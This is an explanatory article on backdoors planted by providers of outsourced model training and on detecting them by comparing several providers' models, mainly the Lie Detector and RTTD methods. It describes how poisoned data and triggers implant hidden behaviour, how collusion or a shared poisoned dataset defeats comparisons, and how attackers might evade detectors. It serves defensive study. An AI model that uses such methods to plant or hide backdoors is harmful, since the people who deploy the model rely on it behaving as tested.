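# Collusion between model providers and the detection of backdoors by comparing their models

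## Backdoors in outsourced training and the reason to compare providers

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights. Training means adjusting those weights on example data until the network does the intended task well. It takes a great deal of hardware and expertise, so many organisations pay an outside company to do it, an arrangement called machine learning as a service. The organisation that orders the model (the client) usually could not retrain it, and has to consider whether the company that trained it (the provider) tampered with it. One way to check, studied in a small literature since 2025, is to order the same model from more than one provider and look for tampering in the differences between the models they return.

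### What the client orders and what comes back

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) described outsourced training in a form that later work has largely kept. The client has a training dataset and sends the provider a description of the network, including the number of layers, their sizes and how they are connected. The provider returns weights. The client then tests the model on a validation set, which consists of labelled examples withheld from the provider, and accepts the model if its accuracy reaches a target. The target may come from a service contract or from a simpler model that the client trained in-house.

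In later versions the client dictates more than this. Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, let the client fix the training procedure as well, and the items on that list matter for everything that follows. Training has to start from some set of weights, the initialisation. These may be random numbers, or they may be the weights of a model that somebody has already trained on a broader task. The computer then takes a small batch of examples, measures how wrong the network's answers are, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error:

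new weight = old weight − η × gradient

The gradient is the slope of the error with respect to that weight, and η is the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move in a single step. An epoch is one pass through the whole dataset, which takes 500 steps with 50,000 images and batches of 100. Training usually runs for many epochs, often with a large learning rate at first and a smaller one towards the end. The schedule specifies the number of epochs and the learning rate over time.

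A provider can depart from any part of such an order, and the weights it returns contain no readable record of the data or settings used to train them.

### How a provider implants a backdoor

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Gu and colleagues built one into a network that recognises U.S. traffic signs. They took pictures of stop signs from the training data, added a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note to each, and changed the labels from stop sign to speed limit. They then trained the network in the ordinary way on a dataset that included these pictures. The network learned to recognise signs, but also to classify a stop sign with a yellow square as a speed-limit sign.

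On ordinary pictures, the backdoored network's average accuracy was 89.3 percent, against 90.0 percent for an honestly trained network, so a client who checked only accuracy would have had little reason to refuse it. With the yellow square in place, it classified about 90 percent of stop signs as speed-limit signs. The trigger also worked outside the dataset when Gu and colleagues stuck a Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled the photograph a speed-limit sign. In the same work, a much smaller trigger, one bright pixel in the corner of an image of a handwritten digit, was enough.

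The altered pictures are poisoned data, and their share of the training set is the poisoning rate. (Usage varies a little. Gu and colleagues add poisoned copies to the clean pictures, so a nominal rate of 10 percent turns 1,000 images into 1,100, of which about 9 percent are poisoned. Other work replaces clean pictures with poisoned ones, and there the nominal rate is the actual share.) Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Lie Detector*, write the provider's training objective as a weighted sum, with α for the poisoning rate:

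total error = (1 − α) × average error on clean data + α × average error on poisoned data

A network that minimises this sum has to perform two tasks at once. The client's validation set measures performance only on the task the client ordered. The other task still shapes the weights, and methods that compare models are attempts to detect its effect on them.

Attackers usually plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data, but a malicious provider controls the whole training run. Gu and colleagues therefore assume it can also change the learning rate or batch size, or set weights by hand. This makes the provider a stronger adversary than an outsider who can only add poisoned examples to a dataset.

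A backdoor's effectiveness is usually measured by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the answer the attacker wants. If a model classifies 90 out of 100 stop signs with a yellow square as speed limit signs, the ASR is 90 percent. The ASR has to be compared with a baseline, since a model that guesses at random among ten classes will give the attacker's answer about 10 percent of the time. Computing the ASR also requires the trigger, which the attacker already has but the client must first discover, or find something close to it.

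### Why a single model is hard to check

Some defences look for poisoned examples in the training data. They do not help here, because the client has only the dataset it sent and the weights it received, and cannot know which data the provider used to train the model.

Trying out possible triggers is practical only in the simplest cases. A computer can quickly test all 784 positions for a single bright pixel in a digit image of 28 by 28 pixels. A pattern of four bright pixels has about 15.6 billion possible placements in the same image, and photographs are far larger. Triggers can also alter the whole picture instead of adding a patch. Jia and colleagues describe attacks that slightly warp the picture or reduce its range of colours in ways that a person would not notice.

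Detectors that work on one model get around this by assuming what a backdoor looks like. Neural Cleanse, which is widely used, assumes a small trigger. It computes the smallest change that pushes inputs into each class and raises an alarm if one class is suspiciously easy to reach. An attacker can evade such a detector with a backdoor that doesn't fit its assumption. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) considers a developer who inspects a third party's model before putting it into a safety-critical system, and concludes that most existing techniques rest on assumptions that do not apply to that developer. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2025) reports that detectors' success depends heavily on how intensely the attacker trained the model on poisoned data, so a good score on a standard benchmark may not carry over to a backdoor planted differently.

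According to *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), a provider can, under standard cryptographic assumptions, construct backdoors that the client will never detect. These backdoors are specially constructed, and an ordinary backdoor from poisoned data may not be as well hidden. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) states more generally that users can easily verify some simple properties of a finished model, but that guarantees about its worst behaviour are hard to confirm.

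A clean copy, meaning a model trained honestly on the same data for the same task, would help the client most. The client could compare it with the provider's model and study the differences. But a client with the means to train a clean copy would not have needed a provider. Wang and colleagues therefore rule out a clean reference model, and the client in their method must use a second model of equally uncertain origin.

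### Differential testing and its assumption

Software engineers faced a similar problem much earlier. Testing a program requires knowing the right output for each test, and for a complex program nobody may know it. In *Differential Testing for Software*, McKeeman (1998) described a way around this that he had used on compilers, the programs that translate source code into a form a machine can run. He gave the same automatically generated test program to several C compilers. If one produced a different result from the rest, he had found a possible bug without working out the correct result beforehand. This technique, called differential testing, replaces human effort with computer time. It is practical because computers can run millions of tests and people have to examine only the few that produce a difference. A related technique is N-version programming, which *Machine Learning Testing*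 (2019) describes as producing several equivalent programs from one specification so that the combination tolerates faults better.

*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) extended differential testing to neural networks. If one self-driving system steers left and the others steer right on the same image, at least one of them is probably wrong, and no one has to label the image to discover this. The method was designed to find ordinary errors, but any search for backdoors also needs its ability to produce disagreements instead of waiting for them to turn up. It starts from an image on which the networks agree and uses gradients to alter the image step by step, so that one network becomes less confident of the shared answer while the others keep giving it. The calculation resembles training, except that the weights stay fixed and the input changes.

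The client would learn very little from comparing outputs on normal inputs, because a backdoored model behaves normally on them. Two models may agree on every picture in the validation set and still give different answers to a stop sign with a yellow square on it. Cross-model detection, the search for backdoors by comparing separately trained models, therefore has to do more than compare these outputs. Lie Detector, the method of Wang and colleagues, searches for a trigger that makes two providers' models disagree. RTTD (Replicate Training To Detect), the method of Jia and colleagues, has several providers repeat the same stretches of training and compares the resulting models.

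Differential testing has its own weaknesses. A difference is not always a fault. McKeeman noted that two C compilers can disagree and both be correct, because the language standard leaves some choices open. The problem is worse for neural networks, since the order of the data and even small variations in hardware make two honest training runs produce different results. Differential testing also cannot determine which system gave the correct answer, which *Testing Deep Learning Models* (2022) lists among the technique's main problems.

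The most serious weakness of the approach is that it depends on a flaw in one model being absent from the others, or at least taking a different form there. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that their method finds nothing when all the tested networks make the same mistake, and that the search becomes harder the more alike the networks are. For backdoors, Jia and colleagues explicitly assume that providers do not collude and that malicious ones do not use identical backdoors or identical training settings. Wang and colleagues make much the same assumption in *Lie Detector* when they describe their two providers as "independent". The methods require these conditions, but real providers may or may not meet them.

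### Four cases for two models

Wang and colleagues list three possible outcomes when a client receives two models: both are clean, both have backdoors, or only one does. It is better to split the case of two backdoored models by whether the backdoors are the same, because what a comparison can achieve depends on this.

| The two models | What happens on a triggered input | What a comparison can reveal |
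|---|---|---|
| Both clean | There is no trigger; the models differ only by chance | Nothing to find, though chance differences may cause a false alarm |
| One backdoored | One model gives the attacker's answer, the other the normal answer | That at least one model is suspect, but not by itself which |
| Both backdoored, differently | Each model responds to its own trigger and not to the other's | That at least one model is suspect; finding both backdoors takes further work |
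| Both backdoored in the same way | Both models give the attacker's answer | No disagreement on the trigger, just as with two clean models |

When only one of two models has a backdoor, common sense may show which one. If a model classifies a stop sign with a yellow square on it as a speed limit sign, that is the model to distrust. In practice, a search rarely finds such a clear trigger. It may return a faint smear of pixels, and networks without backdoors can also misclassify carefully altered inputs, so a wrong answer does not prove that anyone planted a backdoor. Comparing two models therefore requires a further test to distinguish backdoors from these ordinary errors.

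Comparing two models can still reveal their backdoors if the backdoors differ, because each model serves as a more or less clean reference for the other's trigger. Suppose that one model responds to a yellow square and the other to a picture of a flower. The client can find a disagreement on either trigger. The danger is that the client stops after finding the yellow square and deploys the other model, which never passed the comparison.

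Searching for disagreements between two models fails to reveal a backdoor that they share. If both models read a stop sign with a yellow square as a speed limit, the search will not find the yellow square, and the client may take agreement between two bad models as a sign that both are good. Two models with the same trigger but different target answers would still disagree whenever the trigger appeared, and two models with identical backdoors might differ in other ways that a comparison of their internal workings could detect. How much a comparison can still find depends on what else the providers have in common.

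### Collusion and common cause

Two models can have the same backdoor because their providers colluded or because of a common cause. Collusion is deliberate coordination between providers, such as training on the same poisoned data or starting from the same weights to make their models look alike. A common cause is an unplanned source of the same flaw. For example, two providers with no contact may both use a public dataset that a third party has poisoned. *Where the Devil Hides* (2025) examines this danger for detectors of faked face images, which developers typically train on third-party datasets. Poisoned examples in such a dataset put a backdoor into the detectors trained on it. Pre-trained models can also spread a backdoor. Gu and colleagues retrained their backdoored network for U.S. traffic signs to recognise Swedish ones, and the trigger still lowered its accuracy. A single backdoored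 model in a public repository could therefore pass its flaw to many models built on it.

Shared methods can have a similar effect even without any poisoning. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) objects to comparing networks because the same experts may have built them all, using the same methods and making the same errors.

Collusion and a common cause look identical to the client, because in both cases the models agree where they should not. Contractual penalties, or a choice of providers with competing interests, may discourage collusion, but they do nothing about a poisoned dataset that every provider downloaded in good faith.

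The client itself may even be the common cause of matching backdoors. It has good reason to send every provider the same instructions, because honest models that share an initialisation and a training schedule should be more alike, which should make a tampered one easier to spot. It normally sends them the same dataset too. If that dataset was already poisoned when the client acquired it, two honest providers that follow their instructions exactly will train the same backdoor into their models.

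## Recovering a trigger from the disagreement between two models

Lie Detector, the method of Wang and colleagues, lets a client look for a backdoor without knowing its trigger. The client searches for a small change to the input that makes two providers' models behave differently, and treats that change as a candidate trigger. The client then trains each model a little further on clean data to see whether the candidate exploits a planted backdoor or an ordinary weakness. Only part of this procedure needs the two models to differ, and the larger that part is, the more collusion can damage the procedure.

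### What the client and the providers know

The client gives both providers the same clean dataset, network architecture and training settings. Wang and colleagues call the providers "semi-honest", which in cryptography usually describes a party that follows the agreed procedure but tries to learn more than it should. They use the term more loosely, for a provider that may poison the data or alter the weights directly but does not interfere with the client's checks afterwards. The provider may know everything about the architecture and the training process, but it does not know how the client will test the model.

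Detection rates measured on the assumption that the provider doesn't know about the test apply only to attackers who made no attempt to evade the detector. Wang and colleagues claim that this assumption ensures the method withstands adaptive attacks, which are designed with a particular detector in mind, but it only excludes such attacks from consideration. A provider could learn about the test by reading the conference paper.

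The same threat model gives the client no access to the training data. This presumably means that the client still has the dataset it sent out but cannot see what the provider did to it. Without any of that data, the client could not use the method, because the search needs about 1,000 clean examples and the further training needs a tenth of the clean dataset.

### A trigger as a mask and a pattern

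The search needs a way to write down any candidate trigger as a set of adjustable numbers. Lie Detector uses two grids the size of the image, a mask m and a pattern p, and combines them with a clean image x to make a triggered image x′:

x′ = m ⊙ p + (1 − m) ⊙ x

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The original pixel stays where the mask is 0, the pattern replaces it where the mask is 1, and values in between blend the two. With a mask value of 0.25, an image pixel of brightness 100 and a pattern pixel of brightness 200 give 0.25 × 200 + 0.75 × 100 = 125. For a yellow square on a stop sign, the mask is 1 inside the square and 0 elsewhere, and the pattern is yellow.

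The client starts with a mask and a pattern and improves both step by step with gradients, keeping the weights of the two models fixed. DeepXplore alters an image in a similar way until several networks disagree about it, but Lie Detector looks for a single mask and pattern that work on many images, as a real trigger would.

A single mask and pattern cannot exactly reproduce every trigger. Some attacks warp the image, and ISSBA, one of the attacks in the experiments, computes a different faint pattern for each image. For these attacks, the search can at best find a patch that has a similar effect on the backdoored model, which may be enough to expose it.

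### How centered kernel alignment compares two models

To make two models disagree, the search needs a measure of disagreement. Wang and colleagues compare the models' internal features. Comparing final answers would be simpler, but it would limit the method to classifiers, and they also want to examine models that match pictures with captions or write text about them. When a network processes an image, each layer produces a list of numbers, its activations. The lists from two separately trained networks cannot be compared entry by entry, because the tenth number in one has no particular relation to the tenth in the other, and the lists may differ in length.

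Centered kernel alignment (CKA) avoids this problem by comparing how each model arranges the same set of inputs. Suppose that the client runs n inputs through both models and records the activations of one layer. For the first model these form a table A₁ with n rows and p₁ columns, one row per input and one column per feature. The second model gives A₂, with n rows and p₂ columns. CKA turns each table into a square table with n rows and n columns:

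K = H A Aᵀ Hᵀ, where H = I − (1/n) 1 1ᵀ

Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns exchanged, so each entry of A Aᵀ is the product of two inputs' feature lists, and it is large when the model represents those inputs in a similar way. I is the identity matrix, and 1 is a column of n ones. Multiplying by H subtracts the average feature list, so that K records how inputs differ from one another and ignores what they all share. The score is then

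CKA = tr(K₁K₂) / √(‖K₁‖² × ‖K₂‖²)

The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Here it equals the sum of the products of corresponding entries in K₁ and K₂, which is large when the same pairs of inputs are similar in both models. ‖K‖² is the sum of the squared entries of K, and dividing by the square root keeps the score between 0 and 1.

A small example with one feature per model shows how a backdoor affects CKA. The inputs are a plain stop sign, a stop sign with a yellow square, and a speed-limit sign. A clean model gives them the values 0, 0 and 3, which become −1, −1 and 2 after centring. A backdoored model groups the marked stop sign with the speed-limit sign and gives 0, 3 and 3, or −2, 1 and 1 after centring. The CKA of these two models is 9/36, or 0.25. Another clean model with the values 0, 0 and 30 would have a CKA of 1 with the first, because its values differ only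 in scale.

The score doesn't change when the feature space is uniformly scaled, rotated or reflected. Wang and colleagues conclude from this that CKA is independent of architecture, which is true in the sense that the client can compute it for networks with layers of different widths. But two honest networks of different designs may not score close to 1, because they may have learned to arrange the inputs differently.

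Lie Detector adds the candidate trigger to every input. A small patch changes little for a clean model, so it should still separate triggered stop signs from other triggered signs, whereas a backdoored model that responds to the trigger should push them all towards the attacker's class, losing most of the original arrangement. The method searches for a mask and pattern that produce this difference.

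### What the search optimises

The method searches for a trigger that makes the CKA loss large. This loss is 1 − CKA, computed at a chosen layer on triggered inputs. It is 0 when the two models arrange those inputs identically and rises as their arrangements diverge.

A second quantity, the output distribution loss, involves only the suspect model. For a classifier, it uses cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a particular label. This is about 0.1 when the probability is 90 percent and 2.3 when it is 10 percent. Making the loss small on triggered images pushes all of them towards the chosen label, as a successful trigger does. For models that match images and captions, the loss uses similarity between features instead of cross-entropy, and for models that write text, it uses an error summed over the words they produce.

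The third term, ‖m‖₁ + ‖p‖₁, adds up the absolute values of all entries in the mask and pattern. Penalising this sum favours small triggers. Without such a penalty the search could paint over the whole image, and almost any classifier changes its answer when somebody replaces the picture. In the preprint of their paper, Wang and colleagues combine the three terms into one quantity to minimise:

L(m, p) = α × CKA loss + β × output loss + λ × (‖m‖₁ + ‖p‖₁)

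The weights α, β and λ set the importance of each term. (This α has nothing to do with the poisoning rate, for which the preprint uses the same letter.)

The signs in this formula contradict the explanation around it. Wang and colleagues write that the search maximises the CKA loss in order to expose the difference between the models. Minimising L with a positive α does the opposite and looks for inputs on which the two models are as alike as possible. The output loss has a similar problem, because the preprint prints the cross-entropy for classifiers with a minus sign. Minimising that would drive triggered images away from the label y, which the text calls the attacker's target. If y were the correct label of the clean image, the minus sign would make sense, but the text does not define it that way. An objective that matches the described method for classifiers is

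minimise α × CKA + β × cross-entropy with the target label + λ × (‖m‖₁ + ‖p‖₁)

These are probably errors in the write-up, since a program that used the printed signs could hardly have produced the reported results. They still matter to anyone rebuilding the method from the preprint.

The client also does not know the attacker's target. With ten classes, it can run the search for every class, treating each of the two models in turn as the suspect. A model that writes text has no such list of possible targets. The loss for these models contains the attacker's chosen output word by word, and the accompanying description does not explain how the client would obtain that output.

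Wang and colleagues present the comparison as a way to avoid prior assumptions about attacks, but it removes only some of them. The method still assumes that a trigger has the same mask and pattern on every image and, by penalizing size, that it is small. These assumptions suit the triggers whose size the preprint lists, such as 4-by-4-pixel patches on 32-by-32-pixel CIFAR-10 images.

### The claimed link between CKA and the training task

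Low CKA is expected on a trigger because a backdoored model has learned two tasks and a clean model only one. Wang and colleagues present this idea as the "Task-Driven Representational Similarity Theorem". They claim that for two models trained independently on the same dataset, CKA "strongly correlates with their task alignment", and they write the relation as a proportionality. Proportionality is a much stronger claim than correlation, which allows exceptions, and the preprint derives neither. The theorem is better treated as an empirical hypothesis.

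The hypothesis also does not quite cover backdoored models, since a provider that poisons a tenth of the data has no longer trained on the same dataset as an honest one. Even if models with similar tasks tend to have similar features, that would not establish Wang and colleagues' claim that a backdoored model "inevitably diverges" from a clean one, because a backdoor might change only a few features that contribute little to the score.

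More direct support comes from measurements at four successive depths in ResNet-18, a common image classifier, and CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions.

| Layer | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, backdoored | CLIP, clean | CLIP, backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.974 | 0.945 | 0.891 | 0.863 |
| 2 | 0.936 | 0.768 | 0.853 | 0.632 |
| 3 | 0.901 | 0.542 | 0.810 | 0.497 |
| 4 | 0.872 | 0.427 | 0.795 | 0.314 |

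CKA compares two models, so "clean" presumably means a comparison of two clean models, and "backdoored" means a comparison of a clean model with a backdoored one. The backdoor makes almost no difference to the score in the first layer, but by the fourth it roughly halves the score for ResNet-18 and lowers it even more for CLIP. Wang and colleagues suggest that deeper layers represent more abstract content, which a trigger distorts, so they use the fourth layer in their search.

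Clean models do not agree perfectly either, and their scores also fall with depth, to 0.872 and 0.795. A client therefore has to distinguish a backdoor from the normal difference between two clean training runs. The gap at layer 4 is wide enough to make that plausible. But the table gives one value per cell and doesn't show how much the scores vary between pairs of models, which a client would need to know to set a threshold.

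### Fine-tuning as a second test

To distinguish planted triggers from the ordinary errors of clean networks, Lie Detector fine-tunes both models, which means training them further from their current weights, on 10 percent of the clean dataset. It measures the ASR of the recovered trigger before and after, and flags a model as backdoored if

ASR before − ASR after > 0.2

A drop in ASR from 95 to 60 percent leads to a flag, but a drop from 95 to 80 percent does not. The idea is that clean examples do nothing to maintain a backdoor, so further training on them should weaken it. An ordinary weakness depends on features that the model uses for its normal task, and these should survive the training.

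The test reduced false alarms in the experiments of Wang and colleagues, who ran the trigger search with and without it on six kinds of model. Without fine-tuning, the search wrongly flagged 10 percent of the clean ResNet-18 models, 30 percent of the clean models of MiniGPT-4, which writes text about images, and 20 percent of the clean models of the other four kinds. With fine-tuning, the false-positive rate was 0 for all six, and the detection rate stayed at 90 or 100 percent. This reduction would matter in practice because, if 50 out of 1,000 outsourced models had backdoors, a false-positive rate of 20 percent would produce 190 false alarms, nearly four times the number of backdoored models.

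The weak point is the assumption that fine-tuning reliably damages backdoors. *Enhancing Fine Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness Aware Minimization* (2023) reports a case in which ordinary fine-tuning failed to mitigate the backdoor and hardly changed the overall size of each neuron's weights. In the paper's experiments, neurons with larger weights tended to be involved in the backdoor, so a procedure that doesn't change the size of those weights may leave the backdoor intact. Lie Detector would then miss the backdoor, because the ASR stays high and its rule counts the model as clean. This error is more likely with more durable backdoors.

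Fine-tuning also requires some of the computing power that the client lacked. Fine-tuning a small classifier on 5,000 images, ten percent of CIFAR-10's training set, takes little computation, but large models that process both images and text need much more, even for brief training. A client that paid a provider to do the fine-tuning would have to trust it with part of the test.

### Detection rates

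In the main experiments on ResNet-18, Wang and colleagues evaluated 20 clean and 20 backdoored models for each attack, with a default poisoning rate of 10 percent. The attacks were BadNets, which adds a visible patch; Blended, which mixes a pattern into the image; and ISSBA. For CLIP and for LLaVA, which answers questions about images in text, they evaluated 10 clean and 10 backdoored models per attack. The ranges below cover two or three attacks per dataset, and the last column shows an earlier detector's results on the same tasks.

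| Model and dataset | Lie Detector: backdoored models detected | Lie Detector: clean models flagged | Earlier detector: detected / clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0% | DECREE: 90–97.5% / 0–5% |
| ResNet-18, TinyImageNet | 97.5–100% | 0–5% | DECREE: 92.5–97.5% / 0–10% |
| CLIP, Caltech101 | 95–100% | 0–5% | SEER: 90–100% / 0% |
| CLIP, ImageNet | 90–95% | 0–5% | SEER: 87.5–95% / 0–10% |
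| LLaVA, COCO | 92.5–95% | 0–5% | SEER: 80–85% / 10–15% |
| LLaVA, Flickr-30K | 90% | 5–10% | SEER: 80% / 5–10% |

In the version published at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, Wang and colleagues report that Lie Detector improves on the best earlier methods by 4.4 percent for supervised models such as ResNet-18, 1.7 percent for self-supervised models such as CLIP, and 10.6 percent for models that generate text. The preprint's abstract gave 5.4, 1.6 and 11.9 percent. In the preprint's tables, Lie Detector's average detection rate is 1.7 percentage points higher than SEER's on CLIP and 10.6 points higher on LLaVA. These differences match the published figures, which suggests that those figures are percentage points.

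Lie Detector therefore has a clear advantage only on LLaVA. On ResNet-18 and CLIP, the best earlier detectors did nearly as well without the second model that Lie Detector receives from another provider. Its much larger leads over some other methods are weak evidence of an advantage. Two of these methods, TED and MM-BD, detected only 10 to 15 percent of the backdoored LLaVA models and flagged about half of the clean ones, but Wang and colleagues had adapted both from other kinds of model.

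The samples are also small. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, detecting 20 of 20 backdoored models is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 86 percent, and detecting 10 of 10 with a rate as low as 74 percent. Some figures do not fit the stated numbers of models. A detection rate of 97.5 percent is impossible with 20 backdoored models, because each model counts for 5 points, and a false-positive rate of 5 percent is impossible with 10 clean models. Averaging over repeated runs might explain this, but the preprint's tables list no repeated runs. Differences of two or three points therefore deserve little weight.

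In another comparison, across six architectures, Wang and colleagues claim 100 percent detection with no false positives. Their table shows no false positives but gives detection rates of 90 percent for CLIP and LLaVA and 80 percent for MiniGPT-4.

The single default poisoning rate is another reason for caution. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* found that some detectors, including ones that rely on trigger recovery as Lie Detector does, did worse when the training intensity was raised or lowered. That result concerns language models and may not carry over to image classifiers.

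### Which parts need the models to differ

Although the client always orders two models, most of Lie Detector's calculations would also work on one.

| Part of the method | Models it needs | What it responds to |
|---|---|---|
| CKA term | Two | A difference in how the models arrange triggered inputs |
| Output loss | One | Inputs that a small change can push towards a target |
| Size penalty | None | The size of the mask and pattern |
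| Fine-tuning test | One, before and after further training | A recovered trigger that loses its effect |

Only the CKA term compares the two models. The output loss and the size penalty together form a search much like that of Neural Cleanse. If both models contain the same backdoor, the CKA term may provide little signal, since the reasoning behind the "theorem" implies that models that learned the same two tasks should look alike. The output loss can still lead the search to the trigger in either model, and the fine-tuning test can still confirm it.

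The published ablations do not show how well these single-model parts would perform on their own. Wang and colleagues removed the fine-tuning test in one experiment and replaced CKA with three other similarity measures, which worked less well, in another. They did not test the method without the comparison between models. The results of other single-model detectors do not answer the question either. On CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse detected 87.5 percent of the models with BadNets backdoors but only 30 percent of those with Blended and 25 percent of those with ISSBA. DECREE, which also recovers triggers by optimisation, detected at least 90 percent for all three.

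Wang and colleagues use the trigger search as a first screening, meant to set aside pairs in which both models are clean, but they do not give the threshold for this decision in the preprint. If the client bases the decision on CKA, it may mistake two models with the same backdoor for a clean pair and never fine-tune either. The client can avoid this mistake by running the fine-tuning test on every recovered trigger, however similar the two models look, but this takes more computation.

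## Comparing repeated stretches of training across many providers

RTTD, the method of Jia and colleagues, compares providers' models during training and does not search for a trigger. Honest providers that repeat the same short stretch of training from the same weights should return nearly identical models, while a provider that trains a second task into the model should return a different one, whatever the trigger looks like.

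Neural Cleanse looks for a small trigger, while RTTD treats any unusual departure from the training the client ordered as suspect. The client therefore has to know how much honest models usually differ. It can only learn this from honest providers, so two providers are too few.

### Cutting the training into sub-runs

The client picks one primary provider to carry out all T steps of training and divides the training into sub-runs of k steps each. After each sub-run, the primary provider returns the weights and the client sends the next job. For example, if training takes 90,000 steps and k is 2,000, there are 45 sub-runs.

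The client chooses m of these sub-runs at random to check. For each one, it sends the current weights, the data and the settings to all n providers. Each provider trains for k steps and returns its own version of the model. A check covers only that sub-run, because a malicious provider may behave honestly in all the others.

Short sub-runs make tampering easier to see because the chance differences between honest models can build up with every step. These differences would almost vanish if each sub-run were a single step (k = 1), but the client would then have to exchange a full set of weights with the providers at every step, and some providers may refuse such short jobs. Jia and colleagues set k to about five epochs in most of their experiments.

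### The Zest distance

For each pair of returned models, the client computes a single number that measures how far apart they are. RTTD normally uses the Zest distance, which Jia et al. (2022), in *A Zest of LIME*, an earlier paper with the same lead author, introduced for comparing models by their behaviour. For an image classifier it works as follows:

1. Take a reference image and divide it into segments of neighbouring pixels.
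2. Blank out some segments at random, many times over, and record the model's class scores for each masked version.
3. Fit a linear model that predicts these scores from the list of visible segments. Its weights show how much each segment contributes to each class.
4. Do the same for every reference image and join all the linear models' weights into one long list, the signature of the network.

Severi, Pearce and Oprea (2022), in *Bad Citrus*, give the default settings as 128 reference images with 1,000 masked versions each, or 128,000 queries per model. The distance between two signatures u and v is the cosine distance, which depends on the angle between them:

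distance = 1 − (u · v) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

Suppose a picture of a stop sign has three segments: the lettering, the red border and the background. In one model they contribute 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to the class "stop sign", and in another 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The distance between the two models is about 0.02. A third model relies mostly on the background, with values of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7, and its distance from the first is about 0.56.

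The reference images are ordinary images without a trigger, so Zest does not measure how a model responds to its backdoor. It can expose the backdoor only if learning the backdoor also changed how the model responds to ordinary images and their masked versions. Jia and colleagues write that all backdoors alter a model's global behaviour "by definition", but the definition requires a change only on triggered inputs. The claim that backdoors also change behaviour on other inputs is empirical, and their experiments support it for the attacks they tried.

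Comparing weights directly would take less computation. Two objections to it are fairly weak here, because the client holds all the weights, chose the architecture and started every model from the same point. The first, a common one, is that two networks can have the same neurons in a different order, which gives them very different weights but identical outputs. When Jia and colleagues realigned the neurons before comparing, the distances hardly changed. The second, which Severi and colleagues mention, is that comparing weights requires full access to them and the same architecture in both models.

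The main problem is that large networks can behave differently even when their weights are nearly the same. In one test, malicious providers kept their weights close to the starting point, and the distances for their models overlapped with the distances between clean models. Zest and CKA still separated the two groups.

CKA could also serve as the distance measure in RTTD, but it takes more computation and needs the models' internal activations, while Zest needs only their outputs. Comparing outputs on unmasked test images also worked, but it makes evasion easier because a backdoored model has to imitate a clean one on fewer inputs. Jia and colleagues tested whether attackers who knew about Zest could make their models pass as clean. The distances shrank but stayed outside the range for clean pairs, even when the attacker knew the exact reference images. This is stronger evidence than Wang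 and colleagues offer for Lie Detector, whose threat model excludes such knowledge, though Jia and colleagues tested only two kinds of backdoor.

### How 16 providers produce a cluster

The main experiments involve 16 providers, eight clean and eight malicious. Each malicious provider has its own backdoor or its own trigger. Sixteen models form 16 × 15 / 2 = 120 pairs.

| Kind of pair | Number of pairs | Distances to expect |
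|---|---|---|
| Two clean models | 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 | Small and nearly equal |
| Two backdoored models | 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 | Scattered |
| One clean, one backdoored | 8 × 8 = 64 | Scattered, but nearly equal for the eight pairs that contain the same backdoored model |

The client has 120 distances, one for each pair of models, and does not know which pairs are clean. It sorts the distances by size, looks at every set of 28 consecutive values, and takes the set with the smallest variance as the clean cluster. The number 28 comes from an assumption the client must make beforehand, that at least a share r of the n providers is clean. With r = 0.5 and n = 16, at least eight models are clean, which gives at least 28 clean pairs. In the experiment with ResNet-20, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10, all 28 clean distances fell into a single bar of the histogram, while the other 92 spread over a wide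 range.

The size of the stretch protects the client from a false cluster. If the eight clean models are nearly alike, each backdoored model should be about equally far from all of them, so it adds a tight group of eight distances to the list. Eight different backdoors should put these groups at different values, and no single group is large enough to fill a stretch of 28. Eight copies of the same backdoored model would put all 64 mixed distances at about the same value, which is one reason RTTD assumes that malicious providers do not collude. Jia and colleagues also tested a case with collusion.

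A poor guess at r can cause a similar error. A client that assumed that only four providers were clean would look for a stretch of six distances, and could find it within the group of eight distances from a single backdoored model.

### Testing the primary provider

The client then checks whether the primary provider belongs to the clean cluster. It sorts the 15 distances between this provider's model and the others. If the model is clean, seven of these are distances to other clean models and should be similar to the distances within the cluster. The client therefore compares each set of seven consecutive distances in the sorted list with those in the cluster.

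The comparison uses the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures how differently two sets of numbers are distributed. For every possible value, it computes the share of each set that lies at or below that value, and it then finds the largest gap between the two shares. The gap is 1 if all the numbers in one set are smaller than all those in the other. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets came from the same source. The client rejects the primary provider if the p-value is below 0.01 for every stretch of seven. It can run the same test on any other provider without further training. (The printed algorithm has the inequality the wrong way round and would clear exactly the providers that the text condemns.)

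These p-values are approximate. The test assumes independent numbers, but a clean provider's seven distances are normally part of the cluster the client compares them with. The client also accepts the best of several stretches. Both features favour the provider by tending to raise its p-value. In the experiments, clean providers had average p-values of 0.65 to 0.69, where a properly calibrated test would average about 0.5.

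### Detection results

Jia and colleagues ran the experiment 15 times with 16 providers, changing the dataset and training settings between runs. The eight malicious providers used three visible patches of different sizes, a warping attack, an attack that reduces the range of colours, a blended pattern that is hard to detect in the model's internal features, and two attacks in which a second network generates the trigger. Some backdoors were deliberately weak and succeeded only slightly more often than random guessing would.

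RTTD misjudged one of the 240 providers, an accuracy of 99.6 percent. The abstract gives this figure as the share of malicious providers identified, but the table of p-values shows that the mistake was judging an honest provider malicious, with a p-value of 0.002. All the malicious providers had p-values below 0.001. Jia and colleagues point out that a threshold of 0.001 would have avoided the error in these 15 runs, but that threshold would need to be confirmed on new runs.

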